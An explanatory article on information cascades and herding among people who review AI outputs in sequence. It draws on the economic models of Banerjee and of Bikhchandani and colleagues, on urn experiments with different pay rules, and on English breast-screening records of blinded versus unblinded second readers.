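# Information cascades when human reviewers of AI outputs see earlier verdicts

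## How a line of reviewers stops adding information

An information cascade occurs when people who decide one after another give the same verdict regardless of their own evidence, because the earlier verdicts outweigh anything one person could find out alone. Economists worked out the mechanism in the early 1990s to explain fads, fashions and crowded restaurants. It can also arise when companies and research groups have people check the output of their AI systems, since several people often check each item and the later ones can sometimes see the earlier verdicts. When a fifth checker approves an item, the record shows five approvals but may reflect the evidence of only two people.

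### Who sees what

A developer has a model that drafts answers to customers' questions. A *reviewer*, meaning a person who judges an AI output, opens a draft, checks it and records a *verdict*: approve or reject. A model that does this job is an *AI judge*. A second reviewer then opens the same draft, and then a third. A reviewer's *own reading* is what they learn from examining the draft, before taking account of anyone else's verdict. Economists call this a "private signal". The developer sees and acts on only the verdicts, not the readings. It might send out the drafts that most reviewers approve, or train the next model on them, and pass split cases to a further person for *arbitration*. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes majority vote as the standard way to settle disagreement between labellers.

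The developer also sets a *disclosure rule*, which determines what each reviewer sees of earlier verdicts and when. Practice varies considerably. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases, for AI systems that must answer from conflicting documents. The second reviewer of each candidate case read the complete first review before accepting, editing or rejecting the case. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard questions for AI models, second-round reviewers also looked at the first round's feedback while they graded.

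*Blind review* hides earlier verdicts until the reviewer has recorded one. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes such a scheme for vetting test questions, in which no reviewer sees another's assessment. If reviewers disagree, the question goes back to its author, and if they still disagree after revision, it is removed from the pool. A developer can also start with blind review and then show reviewers the earlier verdicts. In *RITE* (2026), an evaluation of AI shopping agents, the interface revealed the automatic verdicts and the reasoning behind them after locking each reviewer's labels. The reviewers then said whether they agreed, but the paper bases its validation on the blind stage because the revealed reasoning may have influenced the later answers.

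### Why two matching verdicts are enough

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently set out the standard model. The example here uses the second paper's set-up, with two possible verdicts, and Banerjee's rule for ties.

A draft is either good or bad, and both are equally likely before anyone reviews it. Each reviewer's own reading is right with probability 0.7. Given the truth about the draft, the readings are independent, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Reviewers see all earlier verdicts but not the readings behind them. They want to be right, and they know that the others do too. A reviewer whose evidence is exactly balanced follows their own reading.

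Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in odds. The odds that the draft is good start at 1 to 1. A reading of "good" multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a reading of "bad" multiplies them by 3/7, so one of each cancels out. After *g* readings of "good" and *b* of "bad",

odds that the draft is good = (7/3)^(*g* − *b*).

Only the difference between the two counts matters.

The first reviewer has only their own reading to go on, so they follow it. Suppose they approve the draft. If the second reviewer reads it as bad, the odds are even (7/3 × 3/7 = 1), and they reject it. If the second reviewer reads it as good, they approve it. Either way, everyone later in the line can infer the second reviewer's reading from the verdict.

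Now suppose both approved, and the third reviewer reads the draft as bad. The odds that the draft is good are 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, a 70% chance, so the sensible verdict is to approve. The third reviewer would also have approved after reading the draft as good, so the verdict reveals nothing about that reading. The fourth reviewer, knowing this, can learn only from the first two approvals and is in the same position as the third. The same is true of every later reviewer, and this repetition of uninformative approvals is the cascade.

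A cascade starts once one verdict leads the other by two. Two matching verdicts at the head of the line produce that lead, but the sequence approve, reject, reject does not, because the first two cancel and leave a lead of one, which a single contrary reading can still balance. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) applies the same threshold to crowds that rank items by comparing them in pairs. Cascades tend to start early because the line avoids one only as long as each successive pair of readings disagrees, and two readings disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The chance that no cascade has started is 18% after four reviewers and 1.3% after ten.

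Reviewers who defer to earlier verdicts can be acting sensibly, not out of laziness or timidity. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. The referee cannot judge quality perfectly, so it would be a mistake to ignore the evidence of the earlier rejection. In the five-reviewer line, the first two reviewers are right 70% of the time, the third and fourth 78%, and the fifth 82%. Yet the third and fourth reviewers' own readings affect the verdict only 42% of the time, and the fifth's only 18%, so the most accurate reviewer adds the least information. Following the crowd helps the reviewer who does it but withholds evidence from everyone further down the line, an effect Banerjee called the "herd externality."

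### Five reviewers, visible and blind

If a developer takes the majority verdict of five reviewers, letting the reviewers see earlier verdicts lowers the chance that the majority is right from 0.837 to 0.819. With visible verdicts, the majority is right if the first two readings are both right and the rest follow (0.49), if the first two split and the next two are both right (0.42 × 0.49 = 0.206), or if both pairs split and the fifth reviewer's reading is right (0.42 × 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.123). These probabilities add up to 0.819. With blind verdicts, the majority is right whenever at least three of the five independent readings are right. The probabilities of exactly three, four and five right readings are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 0.837.

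That is a gap of under two percentage points. With three reviewers, both arrangements give 0.784. A developer who looked only at the majority's accuracy could reasonably conclude that letting reviewers see earlier verdicts hardly matters.

The picture changes when the developer looks at how lopsided the vote was.

| Vote among the five | Visible: how often | Visible: majority right | Blind: how often | Blind: majority right |
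|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 58% | 84.5% | 17% | 98.6% |
| 4–1 | 24% | 84.5% | 39% | 92.7% |
| 3–2 | 18% | 70% | 44% | 70% |

Visible panels are unanimous whenever the first two readings match, which happens with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and about 84% of those unanimous panels (0.49/0.58) are right. Blind panels are unanimous only when all five readings match, which happens with probability 0.168 + 0.002 = 0.17, and almost all of those panels are right. Five approvals therefore multiply the odds that the output is good by (7/3)², or about 5, on a visible panel and by (7/3)⁵, or about 69, on a blind one.

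Suppose the developer accepts unanimous verdicts and sends everything else to arbitration. Out of 1,000 drafts, 580 skip arbitration under visible review, and 90 of those verdicts are wrong. Under blind review, 170 skip it, with two or three wrong. Blind review therefore nearly doubles the arbitrators' load, from 420 drafts to about 830, which is expensive and presumably one reason developers show verdicts. But the main harm of visible review in a short line is false confidence, because a developer who treats the unanimous votes as independent will expect an error rate of 1.4% and get one of 15.5%.

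Showing reviewers earlier verdicts also makes a long line less accurate than blind review. Once nearly every draft has set off a cascade, visible verdicts are right 0.49/0.58 = 84.5% of the time, and adding reviewers doesn't change that. The majority of blind verdicts becomes more accurate with more reviewers. It is right 90% of the time with nine reviewers, compared with 84% for visible verdicts, and about 98% of the time with 25.

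These numbers depend on assumptions, some of which favor visible review. Banerjee says he chose his tie rules to minimize herding. Bikhchandani and colleagues had a tied person toss a coin. Under their rule, the second approval may come from a coin toss rather than a reading, and the long-run accuracy of a visible line drops to *p*(*p* + 1)/(2(1 − *p* + *p*²)), where *p* is the accuracy of a reading. At *p* = 0.7, that is 75.3%. If tied reviewers always sided with the previous verdict, the whole line would copy the first reviewer and be right 70% of the time, no better than one person working alone.

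The assumption that the starting odds are even is also favourable. In Banerjee's best-known example, 100 diners choose between two restaurants, A and B, and A is initially a 51% favourite. Ninety-nine diners have private information that B is better, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second diner's information cancels the first's, so the second diner follows the initial odds and picks A, and everyone after that does the same. The same can happen in a line of reviewers whenever most outputs are good. If six drafts in ten are good and every reviewer knows it, a single approval from the first reviewer is enough to start a cascade.

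Putting the best reviewer first can also make the final verdict less accurate. Suppose the first reviewer is right 75% of the time and everyone else 70%. If the second reviewer disagrees with the first, their readings are no longer tied, so the second defers to the first, whose reading is more reliable. All the later reviewers do the same, and the line is right 75% of the time. Five reviewers would have reached 82% if the first had been no better than the rest. In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar. A developer who starts each review by showing the verdict of a fairly good AI judge is using the opposite order.

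### Agreement with other causes

*Herding* is the broader term for agreement that comes from following earlier verdicts, whether or not it amounts to a full cascade. A reviewer who goes along with two approvals unless the draft looks terrible is herding, but still adds a little information because a rejection remains possible. Laboratory experiments have tested whether people follow verdicts in the way the model predicts, but a row of identical verdicts can also have other causes.

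Anchoring changes how a reviewer reads a draft. A reviewer who has just seen "approve" looks for what makes the draft acceptable, finds it, and forms a different impression than they would have without seeing the verdict. People who label data commonly worry about this, so *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study in which people and language models labelled text together, withheld the model's labels until the annotators had made their first judgements.

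A reviewer who defers still forms their own judgement of the draft but gives a different verdict, for reasons unrelated to the draft's quality. For example, the earlier reviewer may be their manager. Munir and colleagues describe labellers who, under threat of non-payment, try to guess what the client wants to hear. The 1992 papers also mention such alternatives to their own explanation. Bikhchandani and colleagues list penalties for deviance and a taste for conformity, and Banerjee discusses a model in which people herd because they are paid for persuading an employer that they are right.

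Reviewers also copy earlier verdicts to save effort. A reviewer who sees two approvals adds a third without opening the draft, and so never forms a judgment of it. According to Munir and colleagues, workers who check machine-made labels are much more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work needed to disagree.

We can't tell from the records why a second reviewer agreed with the first. In the benchmark that Mishra and colleagues built, the first and second reviewers agreed on the type of conflict in 94.8% of 1,454 cases. In three batches, totalling 343 cases, the second reviewers accepted every first review unchanged. The first reviews may have been excellent. The second reviewers may have reasoned, correctly, that a careful colleague's judgement outweighed a passing doubt of their own, or they may have skimmed. The paper describes its agreement figures as a measure of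 "verification consistency", a fair label that claims less than "independent agreement" would. In a separate exercise, the same team had two people check each label that a panel of AI models had assigned. Both people could see the label, and they agreed with each other 83.5% of the time. The difference between the two agreement rates can't be attributed to the disclosure rule, because the cases and the task also differed.

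The remedy depends on the cause. A reviewer in a cascade can still usefully report what they thought of the draft before they took the other verdicts into account. An anchored reviewer will answer just as sincerely, but the earlier verdicts have already biased the answer, so the developer has to hide them before the review. A reviewer who skipped examining the draft to save effort has nothing to report, and hiding the verdicts helps only if that reviewer then looks at the draft instead of guessing.

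In principle, an outsider can tell a cascade from conformity that rests on penalties by showing the reviewers new evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile. Conformity that rests on penalties grows firmer as more people join, but a cascade is as easy to break at the hundredth verdict as at the third, because no verdict after the second added any evidence. In the example above, suppose the developer gets one more independent reading, which comes out "bad", and shows it to the remaining reviewers. The lead falls from two to one, and the next reviewer goes back to following their own reading. Reviewers who were approving to protect their pay would probably carry on approving.

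All of these differ from *shared error*, a mistake that several reviewers make for the same reason without having seen each other's verdicts. For example, five people might check a false claim against the same wrong web page. Blind review does not prevent this. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one draft in ten contains something that fools every reviewer. Reviewers judge the other nine independently and are right 77.8% of the time, slightly more often than before, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. A unanimous panel of five blind reviewers is now right about 72% of the time instead of 98.6%, and unanimity is twice as common, at 36%. A high rate of agreement therefore does not prove that blind reviewers are good, or that reviewers who can see earlier verdicts are copying.

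An AI judge's verdict can itself be a source of shared error when every reviewer sees it. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) treats both a displayed AI prediction and an earlier person's judgement as evidence that each reader adds to a private impression, and argues that such displays change what the statistics of a crowd mean. Five approvals from people who all saw the same AI verdict may count that one verdict five times. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, those who saw labels proposed by a language model adopted them often enough to pull the overall distribution of labels towards the model's. They worked no faster than the others, but they felt more confident.

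### Scores, reasons and very strong readings

A cascade can form only when verdicts are coarse. If reviewers could report an exact probability that the draft is good, even a slight doubt would change the number, and the next reviewer could infer the doubt from it. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude in their 2021 survey that cascades do not occur if each person's action responds at least a little to their own evidence.

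Scores on a short scale fall somewhere in between, and adding a point to the scale can make the results worse. The survey works through a case with the same 0.7 readings, in which reviewers choose a number between 0 (bad) and 1 (good) and receive a penalty equal to the square of their distance from the truth. If the only options are 0 and 1, the first reviewer follows their own reading and expects a penalty of 0.3. If ½ is added, the first reviewer chooses it regardless of the reading, because it guarantees a penalty of 0.25. Every later reviewer does the same, so their choices reveal nothing about their readings. The typical error (the root mean square) settles at 0.5, compared with about 0.39 for two options by the arithmetic above. With five options the error falls below 0.2, because reviewers can choose ¾ or ¼ and so reveal their readings. A "not sure" button may therefore keep the developer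 from getting information that a forced choice would have provided. This result applies to the squared penalty, and reviewers who face a different one may use the button differently.

Written reasons can convey more than scores if they report the reviewer's own reading of the draft. A reviewer who writes "the second paragraph looks wrong to me, but I am going with the others" has joined the cascade but still shared their evidence with later reviewers. In the model, once people can see the readings behind earlier verdicts, a long enough line can reach any desired level of accuracy. However, a persuasive argument may change how the next person reads the draft, which is why *RITE* discounts its second stage.

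Very strong readings also change the result. At 0.7, no single reading can overturn a lead of two, but reviewers occasionally find nearly conclusive evidence, such as code that crashes on the first run or a cited court case that doesn't exist. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, gave the general analysis of such lines. The line can settle permanently on a wrong verdict only if there is a fixed limit to how strong a reading can be, a result that already appears in their 1996 draft. Without that limit, a reviewer eventually finds evidence strong enough to break a mistaken run, and the line ends on the right verdict. The draft also distinguishes agreement from a cascade in the strict sense, although the two occur together in the simple example. Reviewers must eventually all agree, but a cascade may never form, because each of them would still have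 dissented on strong enough evidence.

This is of limited help to a developer with five reviewers per draft. If one reading in twenty is conclusive, the chance that at least one of the five reviewers has one is 23%. Even in an endless line, the correction can be too slow for an observer to detect, and eventual agreement on the truth does not guarantee *efficient learning*, which requires the expected number of wrong verdicts to be finite. The model also assumes that obtaining a reading takes no effort. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that if it takes even a little effort, people eventually stop obtaining readings, however strong the next one might have been. The reviewer who could have found the missing court case does not look for it, because earlier reviewers approved the draft and looking takes twenty minutes.

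## Urn experiments on herding and on three ways of paying

When five reviewers approve a draft, the developer can't find out what each of them privately thought of it, but an experimenter can find this out in a laboratory by supplying each participant's private evidence. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, did this with two urns and coloured balls. Most later experiments on cascades build on their design, including one that kept the task and changed how participants were paid.

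### Six people and two urns

The blue urn holds two blue balls and one red, and the red urn holds two red and one blue. The experimenter throws a die to pick an urn and doesn't say which it is. Six people then take turns in random order. Each draws a ball, looks at it in private, puts it back and guesses which urn it came from. Everyone learns the guess, but nobody else learns the colour of the ball. After the sixth guess the experimenter reveals the urn, pays two dollars for each correct guess and nothing for a wrong one, and starts a new round.

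The ball a person draws represents a reviewer's own reading of the output, which is right two times in three, and the person's guess represents the reviewer's verdict. After two blue guesses, a person who draws a red ball still faces odds of 2 to 1 that the urn is blue. In the standard model, the first two guesses start a cascade with probability 5/9, and one cascade in five settles on the wrong urn.

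It matters to know which ball each person drew, because the guesses alone are consistent with almost any explanation. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues describe a sequence of guesses that begins A, A, A, B. The first person may have drawn an "a", the next two may have copied that guess regardless of what they drew, and the fourth may have drawn a "b" and followed it. This is rational play under one tie-breaking rule, and an outsider can find a similar explanation for any other sequence. A developer's log of verdicts has the same limitation, since it doesn't show what each reviewer privately judged before seeing the earlier verdicts.

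Anderson and Holt's participants formed cascades. Goeree and colleagues tabulated 45 of the six-person rounds alongside their own data. In 64% of those rounds, a cascade formed and held to the end, and in another 27% one formed but broke. People who drew a ball that contradicted the cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, although under the model they never should. Of those whose ball agreed with the cascade, nearly 5% went against it. In a line of six people, a cascade has at most four guesses left when it starts, so an experimenter can't tell whether one that held to the end would have lasted in a longer line.

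### Most cascades break in longer lines

Goeree and colleagues therefore ran lines of 20 and 40 students at Caltech and UCLA. Each urn held nine balls. A drawn ball indicated the correct urn with probability 5/9 in some sessions and 6/9 in others, as in Anderson and Holt's game. A correct guess earned $1.00 and a wrong one $0.10. The model predicts one cascade per line, which starts within the first few guesses and lasts to the end.

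| Accuracy of a ball | People in line | Lines | Lines with an unbroken cascade | Average cascades per line | Average length, in guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

Cascades formed in every line, and in 297 of the 322 lines at least one of them broke. A short run of copying was usually followed by a dissent and then another run.

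People who broke a cascade held a contrary ball 84% of the time, so the next person could treat the break as a fairly reliable sign of a contrary ball. Doing so cuts the lead to one and makes people's own balls matter to their guesses again. The guess straight after a break matched the guesser's own ball in more than three-quarters of cases.

This gives the line a chance to correct itself, because contrary balls are more common when the cascade is wrong. In Anderson and Holt's data, people broke a cascade roughly 25% of the time with a contrary ball and 5% with an agreeing one. Two balls in three are contrary when the cascade is on the wrong urn, and one in three when it is on the right urn. At those rates, each guess has about an 18% chance of breaking a wrong cascade and a 12% chance of breaking a right one. The lengths in Goeree and colleagues' data fit this pattern. With 40 people and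 six of nine balls matching the urn, temporary cascades lasted 8.3 guesses on average on the right urn and 5.5 on the wrong one.

After the break, the same imbalance favours the right urn. If everyone followed their own ball until one colour again led by two, then with 6/9 balls a broken cascade on the wrong urn would switch to the right one 53% of the time (8/15), and a broken cascade on the right urn would switch to the wrong one only 7% of the time (1/15). The observed rates of correction were lower. In the 20-person lines, 31% of wrong cascades that broke and re-formed did so on the right urn, while 9% of right ones switched to the wrong urn. In the 40-person lines, the figures were 20% and 1%. Averaged over all four versions of the game, 21% of wrong cascades that broke and re-formed switched to the right urn.

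Goeree and colleagues explain the cycle with a model of noisy choice called quantal response equilibrium. In the model, people sometimes choose the worse option, though less often when the mistake would cost them more, and everyone allows for this in others. Every guess therefore carries some information, and in an endless line the group's belief converges on the truth. The model fits the data better if people also give their own ball more weight than Bayes' rule prescribes, which makes the group learn somewhat faster. Under the standard model, a person who breaks a cascade by following a contrary 6/9 ball wins one time in three instead of two in three, so they give up money on average while giving everyone later in the line the evidence from their ball.

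A review line is usually too short for a cascade to form in one direction and then reverse, which takes at least six verdicts, such as approve, approve, reject, reject, reject, reject. If the first two of five reviewers mistakenly approve, the majority can still reject, but only if all three remaining reviewers do so.

Correction also depends on private evidence being weak. Goeree and colleagues ran one further session with 20 people and balls that indicated the correct urn three times in four, and 28 of its 30 lines contained an unbroken cascade. That is a very large jump from 12 lines in 90, though it comes from a single session. Dissent costs more when balls are more accurate. Someone whose ball contradicts a lead of two loses an expected 10 cents by following the ball when balls are 5/9 accurate, 30 cents at 6/9 and 45 cents at 3/4. More accurate reviewers may therefore defer more to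 earlier verdicts, because their colleagues are more accurate too.

### Do people follow too little or too much?

The participants in all these games were too stubborn only if they could have earned more by following. To find out, Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments. This gave him enough people who had seen the same ball and the same earlier guesses to estimate which guess actually paid better. This test is fairer than comparing people with the model, because earlier guessers make mistakes and a sensible person should discount their guesses.

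People followed others too seldom even by that standard. When the data favoured going against their own ball, players stuck with it more than half the time. Weizsäcker calculated that they earned 53% of the possible payoff in those situations, only slightly more than random guessing would have earned. The average player went against their own ball only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, whereas a player who judged other people's behaviour correctly would have done so as soon as the odds passed 1 to 1.

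That threshold roughly explains why Goeree and colleagues' sessions differed. In the standard model, the odds that a ball contradicting a lead of two is wrong are 1.25 to 1 when balls are 5/9 accurate, 2 to 1 at 6/9 and 3 to 1 at 3/4. Cascades crumbled in the first case, mostly broke in the second and held in the third. The reviewers in the earlier worked example, who are right 70% of the time, face odds of 2.3 to 1, slightly above the level at which Weizsäcker's average player follows the others. The match is only approximate because his odds come from observed behaviour, while the model's odds assume that nobody errs.

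Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2013) published a comment on Weizsäcker's test in the same journal. Researchers running other experiments have since raised a different problem, that the standard game can hardly detect people following too much. Nearly every mistake looks like following too little, because following is the right choice once one colour leads by two, and at a lead of one a person with a contrary ball does equally well either way.

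In *Information choice in a social learning experiment* (Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues, 2019), each person in a line of four chose either to draw a ball or to see all the earlier guesses. People could therefore err by relying too much or too little on others. The experiment used the standard urns, where a drawn ball indicates the correct urn two times in three.

For the third person, two earlier guesses are no better than one ball, although they seem better. If both earlier people followed their own balls, their guesses match with probability 5/9, and a matching pair is right 80% of the time. If the guesses differ, the third person can only toss a coin. The overall chance of guessing correctly is 5/9 × 0.8 + 4/9 × 0.5 = 2/3, the same as with one ball. Any chance that the earlier people made a mistake makes the ball the better choice. The fourth person is the first who should prefer the guesses,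 since the majority of three independent ones is right 74% of the time.

Most participants switched too early, choosing at the third position to see others' guesses instead of a ball. The guesses were then less useful to the fourth person, because the third was often a copy. People also sometimes guessed against the information they had chosen, which made the guesses even less reliable. Given how people actually behaved, seeing a ball was the better choice at every position, yet most people in fourth place also chose to see the guesses. According to Duffy and colleagues, participants overlooked that earlier guesses could be tied, copied or mistaken.

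For review lines this may be the more worrying finding, because a busy reviewer has a similar choice between studying the draft and the verdicts. Duffy and colleagues' participants didn't even save effort by skipping the ball. Encouragingly, the same people chose a ball more often when they were second in a line of four than when they were second and last in a pair, although nobody's pay depended on anyone else's guess. Knowing that others will read the verdict may itself lead people to look at the evidence themselves.

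People can also give too little weight to their own information when they see only some of the earlier decisions. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck had people decide in turn whether to invest in a project that was equally likely to be good or bad. Each person received a private signal and saw how many people before them had invested, but not how many had declined. Nobody knew their own place in the line, so a count of zero could mean that everyone before them had declined or that they were first. In theory, anyone who sees zero should follow their own signal. In groups of 10 and 19, people who saw zero gave their signal too little weight and declined more often than they invested. At high counts, the same participants followed the crowd less than they should have. Participants in these groups invested in no more than 40% of decisions,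 compared with almost 60% in theory.

Review tools often hide one side of the record in the same way. A tool may show how many people have flagged an output as harmful but not how many have opened it and found nothing wrong. The count starts at zero. If reviewers behave like these participants, some who think the output is harmful will take the zero as reassurance and leave it unflagged, so the next reviewer will also see zero.

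People who have already drawn a ball give it too much weight. People who have to choose between seeing a ball and seeing others' choices choose the latter too often, and people who see only some of the earlier choices can misread what is missing. The experiments therefore don't support a general claim that people are either stubborn or prone to herding.

### The same task under three pay rules

In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) kept the private signals and public guesses but varied what people were paid for. Under *individual pay*, as in Anderson and Holt's game, each person was paid if their own guess was right. Under *majority pay*, everyone was paid if most of the group's guesses were right. Under *agreement pay*, which Hung and Plott describe as rewarding conformity, each person earned some money for a correct guess and more for matching the majority.

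Cascades appeared under individual pay, as in the original experiment. Goeree and colleagues examined 89 ten-person lines from Hung and Plott's data, apparently those with individual pay. They found a cascade in every line, and in 62% of the lines it never broke. Majority pay sharply reduced cascades, but agreement pay again produced a substantial number. Each person received the same kind of evidence under all three pay rules, so the pay rule changed how much of that evidence showed in the recorded choices.

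An example with five people guessing in turn shows why. The first two have guessed blue, and the third has drawn a red ball. The table gives the third person's chance of earning a reward that depends only on the condition in the left-hand column. It assumes that the last two people each guess the color of the ball they draw.

| Reward depends on | Third person guesses blue | Third person guesses red |
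|---|---|---|
| Own guess being right | 67% | 33% |
| The majority being right | 67% | 74% |
| Own guess matching the majority | 100% | 22% |

Under majority pay, a blue guess by the third person gives blue three of the five guesses, and that majority is right with probability 2/3. An honest red guess leaves the result open. The majority will still be blue unless both remaining people draw red, in which case the five balls are three red and two blue, and red is the better answer. The majority is then right with probability 8/9 if the urn is blue and 4/9 if it is red. Since the third person puts the probability of a blue urn at 2/3, the overall probability that the majority is right after a red guess is 2/3 × 8/9 + 1/3 × 4/9 = 20/27, or 74%.

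The same reasoning applies to everyone in the line. When five balls are equally accurate and the urns equally likely, no method of combining them beats choosing the more common colour. If everyone guesses according to their own ball, the majority guess is that colour. Since all five share the same reward, no one can gain by guessing otherwise while the rest are honest. The group therefore reaches the same result as a blind vote, even though every guess is public.

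As with the earlier blind panels, the majority's accuracy rises only a little, from 77.4% to 79.0%. The larger benefit is that a five-to-nothing vote again reflects five balls.

Mixing the two rewards gives each reviewer a personal stake, but the group's share has to be large to encourage honesty. *Information Cascades, Revisited* (2012), a post on the blog The Noisy Channel, points out that an even split between individual and group success doesn't work. The third person's red guess raises the group's chance by 2/27 but lowers their own by 9/27. By that arithmetic, an honest guess is in the reviewer's interest only if more than 9/11 of the reward, about 82%, depends on the group. A modest team bonus on top of individual scoring would leave a self-interested reviewer's verdict unchanged.

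Majority pay also requires some foresight. The third person has to see that a red guess matters only if the next two people draw red, and then work out what that would imply about the urn. *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* suggests that people may not reason this way. Its participants voted as juries, some all at once and some in turn. Those who voted in turn used what earlier votes implied, but those who voted at once did not reliably work out what it would imply if their own vote were decisive. Hung and Plott's participants nevertheless copied much less under majority pay. They may have reached the honest guess more simply, for example by thinking of it as evidence the group needed.

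*Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) found a similar effect in a different task. People with a self-serving incentive conformed more, and their groups made worse decisions. The paper also describes an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in which people answered general-knowledge questions. Groups whose members could see one another's estimates, or the average, were less accurate than groups whose members could not, but their members were more confident.

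Agreement pay gives people almost no reason to act on the ball they drew privately. In the line of five, the third person collects for certain by guessing blue, but needs two red balls in a row to collect after guessing red. The second person already has a reason to copy, because a matching guess creates the lead that everyone else will want to join. The rule also discourages the dissent that self-correction depends on, because once most of a line has guessed blue, anyone who guesses red gives up the agreement reward whatever the urn's colour.

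Several common arrangements come close to paying reviewers for conformity. A labelling platform may score workers by how often their labels match the majority's, and offer better-paid tasks to those with high scores. A project may drop reviewers whose agreement rate falls below a threshold. A consensus bonus, which everyone on a panel receives if all the verdicts match, is harsher than Hung and Plott's rule because one dissenter loses everyone the bonus. Scoring reviewers by whether an arbitrator upholds their verdicts resembles individual pay if the arbitrator examines the draft afresh, and agreement pay if the arbitrator mainly counts the verdicts.

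Rewarding reviewers for agreeing with the majority does the most harm when they can see earlier verdicts, because they then know what they have to match. Under blind review they have to predict the majority, and an honest reading of the draft may be their best way to do that. Agreement scores are attractive because they can be calculated when the truth is unknown, and economists have designed more careful payments for such cases.

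### How a draft differs from a ball

In an urn experiment, earlier guesses don't change the color of the ball a person draws. These experiments can therefore show people setting their own evidence aside, but not anchoring, in which earlier verdicts change how a reviewer reads the output. Majority pay would not help with anchoring, because an anchored reviewer has no contrary reading to report.

Drawing a ball also takes no effort. Duffy and colleagues mention an experiment by Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) that charged a small fee for a private signal and showed earlier guesses for free. In theory only the first person should pay, but participants bought more signals than that. This is mildly reassuring, but a small fee is a poor stand-in for spending twenty minutes checking citations, forty times a day. Majority pay could further reduce the incentive to check, because each reviewer has only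 a small influence on the shared result. In a blind panel of five with 2/3 accuracy, a reviewer who looks instead of tossing a coin gains about 17 cents per dollar of reward under individual pay. Under majority pay the gain is about 5 cents, since the other four split evenly only 30% of the time. Adopting majority pay, Hung and Plott's better rule, could therefore remove the motive to copy but also lead reviewers to stop reading.

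In the standard urn game, everyone's ball is equally accurate and everyone knows how accurate it is. Real reviewers differ in expertise, and often don't know who gave the earlier verdicts or how good those people are. The jump in Goeree and colleagues' results between balls of 2/3 and 3/4 accuracy suggests that real reviewers' behaviour could depend heavily on how accurate they believe the others are. A reviewer who thinks highly of the first two approvers may defer to them at once, even if they are no better than anyone else. The balls are also drawn independently, which rules out shared errors.

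Participants also had little reputation at stake. In Goeree and colleagues' experiment, they sat at computers, could not talk to one another and were paid in private. A wrong guess cost them ninety cents. A junior reviewer who rejects what a manager has approved risks more than that, even if the rejection turns out to be right. People in many workplaces may therefore dissent less often than participants did in the laboratory.

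The most important difference is that the experimenter can reveal the urn, which both individual and majority pay depend on. A developer can do the same only where it has a *gold answer*, a correct verdict it already knows, as it might for a sum or for code that either runs or fails. There may be no gold answer to whether a reply to a grieving customer is too blunt, and in such cases developers often treat the majority verdict as the truth. Individual pay then becomes agreement pay, because a reviewer is counted as right only for siding with the majority. Majority pay becomes a fixed fee, because the majority verdict is always counted as right.

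## Hiding the first reader's decision in breast screening

Breast screening programmes usually learn from a biopsy or a later diagnosis whether a woman had cancer. Many have two people read every woman's images, and some let the second reader see the first reader's decision while others hide it. English screening centres have done both on a very large scale, and their records are the largest body of field evidence on hiding an earlier verdict from a second reviewer.

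### Two readers and an arbiter

In England, two *readers* examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), a practice called *double reading*. The readers are radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers. Each decides whether to *recall* the woman for further tests or return her to routine screening. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group arbitrates. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall, to keep recalls down. A needless recall causes worry and sometimes a biopsy, but a missed cancer can do far more harm.

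The second reader enters an opinion in the same software as the first. In blind mode, the software shows "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. The first reader chooses the mode, but the second can change it. Guidance from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, updated in September 2024, makes double reading mandatory but blind reading optional, and warns that paper notes may reveal the first opinion even in blind mode.

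### A million women, with the first opinion shown or hidden

When the second reader saves an opinion, the software records whether that reader was blinded to the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used those records for 1,119,191 women screened at 43 centres between 2012 and 2014. The second reader was blinded for 34.2% of these women.

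Second readers who could see the first opinion agreed with it more often, but only when it was a recall. If the first reader recalled a woman having her first screen, the second also recalled her 74.7% of the time when not blinded and 69.8% when blinded. If the first reader did not recall her, the second did so 2.32% of the time when not blinded and 2.33% when blinded. These figures come from a statistical model that allows for the woman's age and for differences between readers and between centres. The raw figures for all the women are similar:

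| | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| First reader recalls | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Readers disagree | 3.57% | 3.37% |
| Readers disagree, where the first recalled | 38.61% | 33.01% |
| Woman recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

If blinding explains the difference in the third row, showing second readers the first reader's decision to recall prevents about one in seven of their disagreements with it. That is herding, but it is far from a cascade, because second readers who could see these decisions still rejected a third of them.

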